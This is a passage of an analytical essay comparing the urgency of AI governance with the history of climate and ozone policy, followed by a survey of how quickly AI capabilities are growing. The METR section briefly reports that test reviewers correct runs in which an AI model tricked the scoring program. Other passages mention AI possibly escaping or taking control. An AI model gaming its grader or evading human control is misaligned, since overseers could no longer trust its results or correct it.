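# Does AI governance have less time than climate policy had?

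## What the argument says and who makes it

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, standards and company commitments that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, which can now write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

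Climate policy, the older field, consists of the measures governments use to cut greenhouse gas emissions and prepare for the warming that remains. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, credits most of the progress so far to a patchwork of efficiency standards, subsidies, research grants and rebates, rather than to the carbon price economists have long favoured. According to the essay, serious concern about warming began in the 1950s, and the current global treaty, the Paris Agreement, dates from 2015.

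Since 2023 a number of researchers and company heads have compared the two fields to make a point about time. The time-pressure argument is the claim that AI governance must act faster than climate policy did, because the time in which action can still work is shorter. Its proponents rarely set it out in full. Put together from their various statements, it runs as follows:

1. AI changes much faster than the climate does.
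2. AI could cause serious harm within years.
3. After some point, effective action is no longer possible.
4. Institutions left to their usual pace take decades, as they did on climate.
5. So AI governance must start, and finish, sooner than climate policy did.

The window for action is the period in which a given measure can still prevent a given harm at acceptable cost. The governance lag is the time from the first credible warning to a rule that changes behaviour. It consists of the *s* years governments take to begin serious work and the *d* more years they take to bring a working rule into force. If the window closes *T* years after the warning, the rule arrives in time only if *s* + *d* ≤ *T*. A lag of 30 years is therefore harmless if the window stays open for 50 years, but too long if it closes after five. The premises about AI's speed, early harm and a closing point are reasons to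 think that *T* is small, and the premise about institutions is a reason to think that *s* + *d* is large.

Speed alone is therefore weak evidence that time is short. If people could easily reverse a technology's harms, they would still have time to govern it however fast it moved. The time available also differs between measures. A duty to test models before release could still do some good long after a ban on building them had become impractical.

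### From Hinton to Hopkins

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research in the 1980s helped to found modern AI, had just left Google when he gave an interview on 5 May 2023. According to Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), he thought that AI could be a more urgent threat to humanity than climate change. Fortune (2023) quoted him as not wanting to "devalue climate change", which he called a huge risk too, but introduced his remark by saying that even the threat of climate change doesn't compare to AI. Hinton was comparing the urgency of the two threats, but Fortune presented his remark as a comparison of their size, a mistake others have made since.

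By October 2023 the argument had become more detailed. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risks from AI, told world leaders that they had a "fleeting window of opportunity". It argued that the window was open because frontier models were powerful enough to alarm people but not yet to threaten extinction, and because only a few companies could build them. On this account, the window closes when either condition no longer holds.

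Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, stated the premise about institutions that same month, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. In a statement carried by DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023), he complained that the world had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change and was living with the consequences. "We can't afford the same delay with AI," he added. He still drew on climate policy for his remedy, an international body for AI modelled partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*.

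Sixteen months later, Hassabis sounded less hopeful at a summit in Paris where the United States and Britain declined to sign the communiqué. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports that he pointed to climate as a sign that countries now cooperate less, and described the time left before human-level AI as relatively short. He had earlier used climate as an example of a delay to avoid, but was now using it as evidence that the delay would probably happen again.

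The most cited version comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), a paper by 25 researchers, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field. *Science* published its final form in May 2024. They observed that the world had taken decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and continued, "for AI, decades could be too long." They wrote that nobody knows how long the missing capabilities will take to develop, and asked only that governments take seriously the possibility of AI that outperforms people in many critical domains within that decade or the next. They argued for haste on the grounds that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They did not estimate how bad either mistake would be, and much of the later dispute is about this comparison.

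In 2026 people who work on climate took up the argument. Daniel Raimi, of the American research institute Resources for the Future, called AI "climate change on steroids" in the institute's magazine, Resources. He wrote that both dangers are global and could be existential and irreversible. But the gravest climate risks are decades or centuries away, whereas some AI experts describe catastrophe within several years, so in his view work to reduce the risk must begin immediately. Raimi did not claim to know how likely such a catastrophe is. He drew on the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued in 2014 that even an unlikely climate disaster can justify strong policy if it would be bad enough. This reasoning does not require a confident forecast, but the chance of catastrophe must still be more than negligible, since otherwise any disaster that someone can imagine would justify emergency laws.

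Schwab made a similar argument in a 2026 article, drawing on work in both climate governance and AI safety governance, the subject of the research team Schwab leads at the training organisation Arcadia Impact. The article argues that AI is advancing far faster than climate change did, and that there may be only years to take precautions, compared with the decades climate policy had. When a reader working on climate asked what the AI community should do differently, Schwab agreed that the article described the problem more than it offered a plan.

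All these proponents treat the slowness of climate policy as common knowledge and give it a sentence or two. None asks whether the same causes would also slow AI governance. The proponents are also not wholly independent, since Hinton appears twice in this history and Hassabis runs one of the laboratories whose products he wants governed.

### Sooner, not bigger

Jack Hopkins's newsletter of 15 September 2026 is the fullest attempt to separate how soon a danger will arrive from how large it is. A few days earlier, Hopkins had called AI a bigger priority than climate change, then decided that the statement was too broad. In *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t*, Hopkins (2026) no longer claimed that AI is the larger danger, only that it will arrive sooner. Warming has inertia because oceans absorb heat over centuries. A climate scientist who predicted collapse in eighteen months would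 lose credibility, whereas people who run AI companies talk publicly about months. Hopkins also conceded the comparison's main weakness: thermometers record warming, while AI catastrophe is a forecast made largely by people who work in the industry.

Climate inertia is more of a problem for the argument than Hopkins allows. Carbon dioxide already in the air commits the world to warming that arrives decades later, so the time to prevent a given amount of warming runs out long before anyone feels it. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026), by Anandi Hattiangadi, Devdatt Dubhashi and four colleagues, makes this point, arguing that for even a slim chance of avoiding climate catastrophe, the world must cut emissions by 18 percent before the end of the decade. The time-pressure argument has to compare how long there is to act on each problem, and the dates at which the damage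 arrives are only a rough guide to that.

Whether AI is a worse danger than climate change is a separate dispute. The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) states one side in its title. Bhattacharya and Bera take the other side in *Our house is on fire*, a climate newsletter from the Indian paper *Mint*. The journalist Chico Harlan (2026) presents both views in an article that *Asharq Al-Awsat* ran in Arabic. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks AI is the likelier cause of human extinction, while the environmental policy scholar Leah Stokes answers that climate change is already killing people. Either of them could be right without settling how much time AI governance has, because the more urgent problem isn't necessarily the more harmful one.

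The argument also does not imply that climate deserves less effort. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben regards the greenhouse effect as by far the biggest threat the world has faced, yet in *A human environmentalism* he also finds the warnings about AI serious enough to justify shutting the technology down. The two problems need not compete for money if *To Address AI Risks* is right that AI safety measures would cost a trivial sum compared with the trillions needed to rebuild the world's energy supply. Political attention is harder to share. Harlan noted that the Chinese and American presidents, about to meet in Washington, would probably discuss AI safety and probably not the climate. Hopkins insists that both problems deserve serious attention, but ends by calling attention the scarce resource and saying that urgency should decide where it goes. A reader could fairly take that as advice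 to shift attention away from climate for a while. But that advice assumes that attention to one problem comes at the expense of the other, and the time-pressure argument does not include that premise.

### Start sooner, legislate faster, or slow AI down

The conclusion that governance must "start, and finish, sooner" covers three policies. In the notation above, governments can begin earlier (shortening *s*), make rules faster (shortening *d*), or hold back the technology (lengthening *T*).

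Starting earlier is the least demanding option. Governments can hire experts, require companies to report incidents and build up regulators before anyone agrees on the final rules. Bengio and colleagues wanted these capacities in place immediately. They also proposed a trigger rule, which is agreed in advance and takes effect only when a measured threshold is crossed. Strict requirements would apply automatically if AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. Such a rule is attractive because people who disagree about AI timelines, the forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, could still agree on it. Legislators do the slow work beforehand, so *d* shrinks to the time it takes to detect that a model has crossed the threshold.

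Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons* (2025) argues for making rules more quickly so that regulation keeps pace with technology. Its example is deepfake pornography. Attempts to regulate it began to appear around the world only in 2019, years after the practice did, and by then they were too rigid to cover the new ways people were using the tools. This example only partly supports faster rulemaking, because the rules failed for being rigid as well as late, and rules written sooner might have been just as rigid.

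Slowing AI down is the most demanding of the three. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* describes it as a call for a global slowdown of AI development. Someone may accept every premise of the time-pressure argument and still reject a slowdown, for instance because they think too much medical research would be lost or that rivals would ignore it.

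The 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks* accepted the premise about speed but drew a calmer conclusion. It expected AI to move faster than climate change, "possibly much faster", and held that in that case safety work would have to speed up or regulation would have to slow the technology. Yet it mainly advised working for the long term, by building organisations and shifting public opinion, because it placed the really serious risks in the middle and long run. This advice depends on the essay's judgement about when those risks will arrive.

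### Where the objections fall

Critics object most strongly to the premise that serious harm could come within years. Hattiangadi and colleagues call it baseless to expect imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. They argue that progress depends on model design, hardware, data and training environments, any of which could become a bottleneck, and that nobody can give a precise route to AGI. From this they infer that the risk of an AI apocalypse is vanishingly small. That inference is too quick, because not knowing the route means AGI could arrive sooner or later than expected.

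Michael Vermeer, a specialist in technology and security at the research institute RAND, objects to the forecasts. In the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), he calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues had studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They found that all three would require human action and that anyone attempting them would face significant constraints, but they could not rule them out. Vermeer's objection is strong against confident predictions of extinction by a given year, but weaker against the premise, which concerns serious harm. Raimi lists mass job losses and widespread disruption of critical infrastructure among the more plausible outcomes, and neither depends on a theory of how humanity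 might end.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate practitioner, disputes the premise that action becomes impossible after some point. It argues that the climate movement "built a cliff that wasn't there" when it let people treat 1.5°C of warming as an edge, although the science described many thresholds at different temperatures. AI may likewise have no single moment at which it turns from safe to dangerous. The paper also calls for more societal adaptation, which means reducing the damage a capability does once it exists rather than preventing the capability. If adaptation works well, people can still act usefully after they miss the chance to prevent something. *To Address AI Risks* agrees that most AI harms grow gradually but makes an exception for the point at which AI could escape human control, and adds that nobody knows where that point lies.

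Some supporters of the argument object to its premise about slow institutions. Hopkins estimates that climate policy needs the cooperation of eight billion people, while AI governance needs that of a few thousand people in about five companies. *Notes from the other existential risk* gives a similar count, but adds that AI's large benefits make restraint harder to argue for than it ever was with fossil fuels. Savage Minds' *The Lesson for AI From Climate* is more pessimistic, arguing that the United Nations is now setting up the same system of expert panels and global dialogues for AI that failed to bring emissions down.

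Two further objections do not dispute any of the four premises. The first is that rules written early, when little is known, will be bad, so finishing sooner may lead to a worse result. This challenges the step from the premises to the conclusion, particularly the judgement of Bengio and colleagues that preparing too early is a less serious mistake than preparing too late. The second concerns deadline framing, which means presenting a risk as a date or threshold after which action comes too late. Even an accurate deadline can do harm in public debate if people give up when it passes or stop listening when nothing visible happens.

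Finally, some critics reject climate as the yardstick. They dispute the clause "as they did on climate" and the assumption behind it that one slow case shows how long institutions usually take. *To Address AI Risks* uses the climate parallel but suggests that limits on the spread of nuclear weapons may in one respect be a better model, because clean energy can now beat its rivals on price and safe AI probably never will. How much the climate record can show about AI depends on what delayed climate policy.

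## How long climate policy took, and why

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published the first calculation of global warming from human emissions in 1896. Other scientists dismissed it as faulty, according to *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect*, part of Spencer Weart's history of climate science for the American Institute of Physics. The history adds that most people thought humans were too weak to disturb a climate that nature kept in balance. In 1938 Guy Stewart Callendar, an English steam engineer, argued that the warming had already begun. He persuaded few scientists and expected the warming to be beneficial anyway.

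Better measurements made the idea harder to dismiss. In 1958 Charles Keeling began recording carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Five years of readings there and at the South Pole showed a rise of 1.36 percent, which meant that about half the carbon dioxide from burning fuel was staying in the air. Keeling and four other scientists explained this in an appendix to *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee that Lyndon Johnson released in November 1965. They forecast that by 2000 the air would hold about 25 percent more carbon dioxide than in the 19th century, perhaps enough to change the climate markedly, but they could not yet say by how much. In their conclusions, they recommended taking more measurements and studying ways to make the Earth reflect more sunlight, such as spreading bright particles over the oceans for about $500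 million a year, but they did not propose burning less fuel.

Scientists produced a usable estimate of warming in 1979, after nine of them met for five days at Woods Hole in Massachusetts. Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C. They also thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by several decades. The foreword therefore warned governments that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." The climate scientist Nicholls (2019) called the report an example of good science and its predictions a success. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was still 3°C.

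Climate became a matter for heads of government in 1988. During a summer of record heat and drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a committee of the US Senate that warming was under way. A conference in Toronto called for strict limits on emissions, and governments founded the IPCC. AIP's *Timeline (Milestones)* (2025) gives the sequence that followed:

- 1990: the IPCC publishes its first report.
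- 1992: governments agree the UN climate convention in Rio de Janeiro, but the United States blocks calls for stronger action.
- 1997: the Kyoto Protocol sets emission targets for industrialised countries.
- 2005: Kyoto takes effect without the United States.
- 2009: the Copenhagen conference fails to produce a binding agreement.
- 2015: under the Paris Agreement, nearly all countries promise to set their own targets and report on them.

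The IPCC has slowed down. Its second report came five years after the first, but its sixth, in 2021, came about eight years after the fifth. Nobody is sure when the next will appear. National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* points out that this could complicate the 2028 global stocktake, when countries are due to review their progress under the Paris Agreement. An AI panel modelled on the IPCC, such as the one Hassabis proposed, would have to report much more often.

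### What the policies achieved

Global emissions have not clearly begun to fall. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that they came to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, about 0.1 billion less than in 2024. But Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explains that the estimate is too uncertain to show whether emissions have peaked. By Savage Minds' count, emissions are more than 50% higher than when the IPCC first reported.

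Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will probably fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, partly because the war in Iran raised oil prices. But Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026) also reports that researchers expect total carbon dioxide emissions, which include those from clearing land, to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) lists earlier small dips in fossil emissions in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2009, and emissions started rising again after each one.

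The outlook for future warming has improved more than one would expect from the emissions figures. Climate Action Tracker, a project of NewClimate Institute and another research organisation, estimates how warm the world will be in 2100 if governments keep their current policies. Its estimate fell from about 3.6°C in 2015 to about 2.6°C in 2025, according to NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years*. The 2026 estimate is slightly worse, at 2.7°C, according to Common Dreams' *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31* (2026). Almost all the improvement came in the first five years after the Paris Agreement. La Opinión's *Cinco años sin avances* reports that since about 2020, advances in some countries have only offset reversals in others.

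UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming under current policies, down from 3.1°C in 2024, but its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that drop to a change of method. If countries carry out their pledges in full, UNEP now expects 2.6°C, compared with 2.3 to 2.5°C a year earlier. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) attributes the worse outlook to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions. Dawn puts the warming expected at the time of Paris at around 4°C, which would make the fall since then to 2.8°C larger than the tracker's.

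Nobody can observe a world without climate policy, so it is hard to say how much of this fall the policies caused. NewClimate Institute credits the Paris Agreement with investment and national reforms that probably would not have happened otherwise. Solar panels also became much cheaper, which would have cut some emissions regardless of the treaty, although public subsidies had helped to create the market for them. UNEP's review of over 220 climate policies is more direct evidence, since it found that many of them cut emissions. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) reports that renewable capacity has grown three times faster than expected since Paris, and solar power seven times faster. Savage Minds' verdict that "the needle did not move" is therefore right about total emissions but too harsh on climate policy as a whole.

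Governments can also undo earlier climate policies. The US Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022. The Trump administration has since ended tax credits for solar and wind projects, relaxed fuel-efficiency standards and ordered coal plants to stay open longer than planned.

### Three decades, or four years?

The time-pressure argument treats the climate delay as a single length of time. It had several parts, which the table counts in calendar years.

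| Part of the delay | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific recognition | Arrhenius's calculation, 1896 | Charney report, 1979 | 83 |
| Political recognition | Charney report, 1979 | Founding of the IPCC, 1988 | 9 |
| Negotiation of a first treaty | Founding of the IPCC, 1988 | UN climate convention, 1992 | 4 |
| Negotiation of binding targets | UN climate convention, 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 5 |
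| Ratification | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Kyoto takes effect, 2005 | 8 |
| Implementation | Kyoto takes effect, 2005 | No sustained fall in global emissions by 2026 | 21 so far |
| Physical response | A change in emissions | Most of its effect on temperature | Several decades |

The governance lag runs from the first credible warning to a rule that changes behaviour. For climate, the better starting date is 1979, when the Charney report usefully predicted the size and nature of the effect. The 1965 appendix has some claim to be the first warning, but it said that such a prediction could not be made at the time. The 1992 convention did not require any particular country to cut its emissions by a set amount. Kyoto did, and it took effect in 2005, the same year the European Union opened a market that capped emissions from power stations and factories. The lag was therefore 26 years. In the notation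 of the time-pressure argument, governments took nine years to begin serious work (*s*) and another 17 to bring a working rule into force (*d*).

Other dates give very different answers.

| Counting from | To the first treaty (1992) | To binding targets in force (2005) | To Paris (2015) | To 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | 96 | 109 | 119 | 130 |
| Report to Johnson, 1965 | 27 | 40 | 50 | 61 |
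| Charney report, 1979 | 13 | 26 | 36 | 47 |
| Founding of the IPCC, 1988 | 4 | 17 | 27 | 38 |

The familiar figure of three decades roughly fits several of these pairs of dates. *Savage Minds* counts "more than three decades" from the first IPCC report in 1990 to the present. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025), an article on what AI summits could learn from climate summits, counts 21 years from the first annual UN climate conference in 1995 to the Paris Agreement in 2015. The gap is 20 years, since Paris was the 21st annual conference.

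The lowest figure in the table is four years, from the founding of an expert panel to a treaty that almost every country joined. Governments can evidently agree quickly when the agreement requires little of them. Ratification can also be quick. The Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target, took effect in less than a year, while the Kyoto Protocol took just over seven.

Countries also moved at very different speeds, so an average across all governments would understate how quickly a willing one can act. Finland began taxing carbon in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991, about a dozen years after the Charney report. The United States passed its large subsidy law 43 years after the report.

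A comparison of climate and AI has to count from the same kind of event in both cases. Counting climate from Arrhenius and AI from the public alarm of 2023 makes the climate delay look enormous. But AI also had early warnings that few people took seriously. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. Counted from then, AI governance has already had 75 years.

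### The ozone treaty

The ozone layer is a natural comparison for climate, as another global danger that governments had to handle. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 governments agreed the Vienna Convention, which, like the later climate convention, set no limits. The Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987 and in force from 1989, required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments soon strengthened it, and industrialised countries had ended almost all CFC production by 1996.

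The early stages of ozone policy were not much quicker than those of climate policy. Governments agreed on a first ozone treaty 11 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and on the climate convention 13 years after the Charney report. The later stages differed much more. Binding limits on CFCs took two more years to negotiate and 16 months to enter into force, while the Kyoto targets took five years to negotiate and seven to enter into force. Most importantly, CFC production fell steeply once the limits applied.

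This was possible partly because a small number of chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supplied about a quarter of the world's output. Governments could therefore regulate these producers rather than everyone who owned a refrigerator. Fossil fuels are far harder to control in this way because most of the economy runs on them and many countries produce them.

CFCs also had substitutes. Other propellants already worked in spray cans, and chemists knew of compounds that might replace CFCs in refrigerators, though these were not yet ready for sale. Regulation was partly responsible for these substitutes. DuPont had cut back its research on alternatives when it expected no new rules, and revived it when limits became likely. A rule can help create the technology that makes compliance affordable, if that technology is already fairly close.

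Progress was easy to measure because governments could count the tonnes each company made, and scientists could track ozone and chlorine in the atmosphere. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The "ozone hole" alarmed the public, but researchers had not settled its cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

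The protocol also penalised countries that stayed out. Its members had to stop importing CFCs, and later products containing CFCs, from non-members. A company that moved to a non-member country to escape the limits would therefore lose its main customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them do so. Every country eventually joined. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, so the treaty slowed global warming as well.

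Even with this treaty, the ozone layer is recovering slowly, because CFCs remain in the air for decades. Scientists expect it to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and in the 2060s over Antarctica.

### Why climate took longer

The ozone case supports the main objection to comparing AI governance with climate policy, which is that organised opposition, high costs and the temptation to let other countries do the work delayed climate policy more than slow science did. If that is right, knowing that AI leaves less time is not enough to work out what would delay its governance or how to speed it up.

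Slow science does explain much of the delay before 1979. Arrhenius and Callendar had theories that their colleagues had reason to doubt, and measured temperatures did little to support them. The 1965 appendix acknowledged that the world had cooled by about 0.1°C between 1940 and 1960, although more than 40 percent of the rise in carbon dioxide from fossil fuels had occurred in those years. In 1974 scientists still considered cooling from dust and smoke about as likely as warming, according to AIP, and expert opinion favored warming only from around 1977.

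Scientific uncertainty explains much less of the delay after 1979. If it had been the main obstacle, policy should have sped up as the science became firmer. Yet governments agreed the climate convention three years before the IPCC detected human influence in the warming, and the Kyoto Protocol four years before the IPCC's 2001 report effectively ended the scientific debate. Emissions kept rising after 2001, and the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009. The political scientist Bentley Allan, quoted in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that scientists got climate onto the political agenda by presenting it as a security problem that might end in catastrophe, even though large uncertainties remained.

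Industry worked to delay action. By the late 1970s, Exxon's own scientists were warning its managers that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. In 1989, a year after the founding of the IPCC, fossil-fuel companies and other American industries formed the Global Climate Coalition. According to AIP, its purpose was to persuade politicians and the public that the science was too uncertain to justify action. Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists went further in a statement quoted by Eos. She directly blamed the present state of the climate on "deception and obstruction" by fossil-fuel interests, along with too little action by rich countries.

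It is harder to say how long the lobbying delayed climate policy. The coalition dissolved in 2000, but the oil lobby kept its influence in Washington, so what happened afterwards doesn't show how fast policy would have moved without lobbying. In the ozone case, American companies that made and used CFCs also formed a lobby, in 1980, and also stressed the gaps in the science. But DuPont came to support international limits in 1986, when substitutes looked feasible and a global rule would bind its competitors too. Organised opposition alone therefore cannot explain why climate policy took so much longer. Opposition was far stronger where a rule threatened a company's main product and the company had nothing comparable to sell instead.

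Cost also held back governments that had no wish to protect oil companies. Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions costs a country *C* and prevents damage worth *B* worldwide, with a share *p* of that damage falling on the country itself. The world gains whenever *B* is greater than *C*, but a country that considers only its own interest will act alone only if *pB* is greater than *C*. If *B* is $100, *C* is $40 and *p* is 10 percent, the country would pay $40 for a benefit of $10. It does better to wait for others to cut, which economists call free-riding, and so does every other country in the same position.

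American officials calculated that acting on CFCs would repay the United States many times over in avoided skin cancers, even if no other country acted. But for fossil fuels, *C* was high for decades. According to AIP, solar and wind power became able to compete with fossil fuels in some regions in 2016. The tracker's projections began to improve at about the same time, which fits the view that cost had been a large part of the problem. But the Paris Agreement also dates from those years, so we can't separate its effect from that of cheaper technology by timing alone.

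The American rejection of Kyoto is the clearest sign of free-riding in the record. In July 1997, five months before negotiators finished the treaty, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound industrialised countries but not developing ones. Perlo explains that the objection was that American industry would face limits while China could keep fuelling its growth with coal. Lobbyists had campaigned on this point, so the vote is also evidence of their influence. But its unanimity suggests that the worry about competitors extended well beyond the politicians the industry had won over.

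Poorer countries were exempted because rich countries had caused most of the warming up to then, and poorer ones did not want to give up growth to repair it. Moving faster would not have settled that disagreement about fairness. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar one by giving poorer countries more time and, later, money.

Supporters of the time-pressure argument can accept all this. If competition between countries also holds back AI governance, rules will be slow to arrive whether or not the danger comes early. Savage Minds calls AI "climate's first-mover problem running again at ten times the speed", and Perlo sees the same tension between the United States and China at the AI summits. But the objection does show that we can't conclude AI policy will take decades just because climate policy did. Institutions can move at different speeds. AIP's timeline notes that governments rebuilt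 whole industrial economies within a few years during the First World War.

Even the pace of ozone policy could be too slow for AI governance. The Montreal Protocol took effect 15 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, even though there were few producers, substitutes were feasible and the country that led the talks stood to benefit greatly. If an AI measure had to be in place within five years, a treaty that took as long would arrive ten years too late. The American ban on CFC spray cans came four years after the warning and would have met that deadline, but it covered only one country and one kind of product.

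## How fast AI is changing

The best-known evidence on the speed of AI is a chart by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It tracks each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the time horizons of several models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

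### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a set of self-contained tasks that a program can score, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

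The AI model then attempts each task six times, with software tools to work with. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program, and correct the scores. Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer. One way to write it is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* controls how steeply that chance falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. Asking for a higher success rate can shorten the horizon a great deal. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent.

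Two of Lee's figures give a rough estimate of how quickly the horizon doubles. It rose from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 35 months, a 180-fold increase. That is about 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. METR instead fits a line through all the models that set records. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Progress seems to have sped up, although the shorter periods contain fewer models.

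A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human professionals about 12 hours. AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster. A model with this horizon cannot necessarily replace an employee for a day and a half, because METR's professionals start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire, and take longer than someone who already knows it. Results also vary between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

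### The latest figures

By early 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for METR's test to measure. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few failures to mark the upper limit of its ability, and METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The rough calculation above gives a doubling time of 5.6 months at the lower limit and 3.5 months at the upper. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because in January METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours in May. METR then warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

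METR's researchers responded with a new set of tasks, many longer and more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

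AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, including some who expected rapid progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a 20 percent chance of more than 40. By March, Cotra (2026) thought this forecast was much too conservative, as explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The result of about one working week, or 40 hours, is close to the top of the range Cotra gave in January.

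The comparison isn't exact, because the tasks have changed. METR had also revised its tasks in January, which was the main reason its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. We can be confident that the horizon has doubled at least every seven months or so, but much less confident about whether it now doubles every three months or every five. METR has seen no slowdown yet, so it can't tell from the data when growth will level off.

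### Computing power, paid work and users

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI development, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, doubling every five or six months.

Computing power is only an input, though, and models can improve without larger training runs. That is largely how they improved in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, to improve how it reasons. Between January and October, leading models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 percent to about 25 percent.

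The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work than exam questions are. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a standard that people judge at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent, more than 16 times as much. Two other leading models scored about 21 percent in the same table, so a single release accounted for much of the rise. Scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so the top score can double only once more.

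AI has also spread quickly. In July 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, compared its adoption with the internet's. More than a billion people use AI four years after ChatGPT's release, whereas the internet took about a decade to grow from tens of millions of users in the mid-1990s to a billion in 2005. But AI companies could reach people through existing phones and connections, while the internet's growth depended on laying cables. User counts also don't measure how much people use AI, so a person who asks one question a month counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day.

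### AI at work on AI

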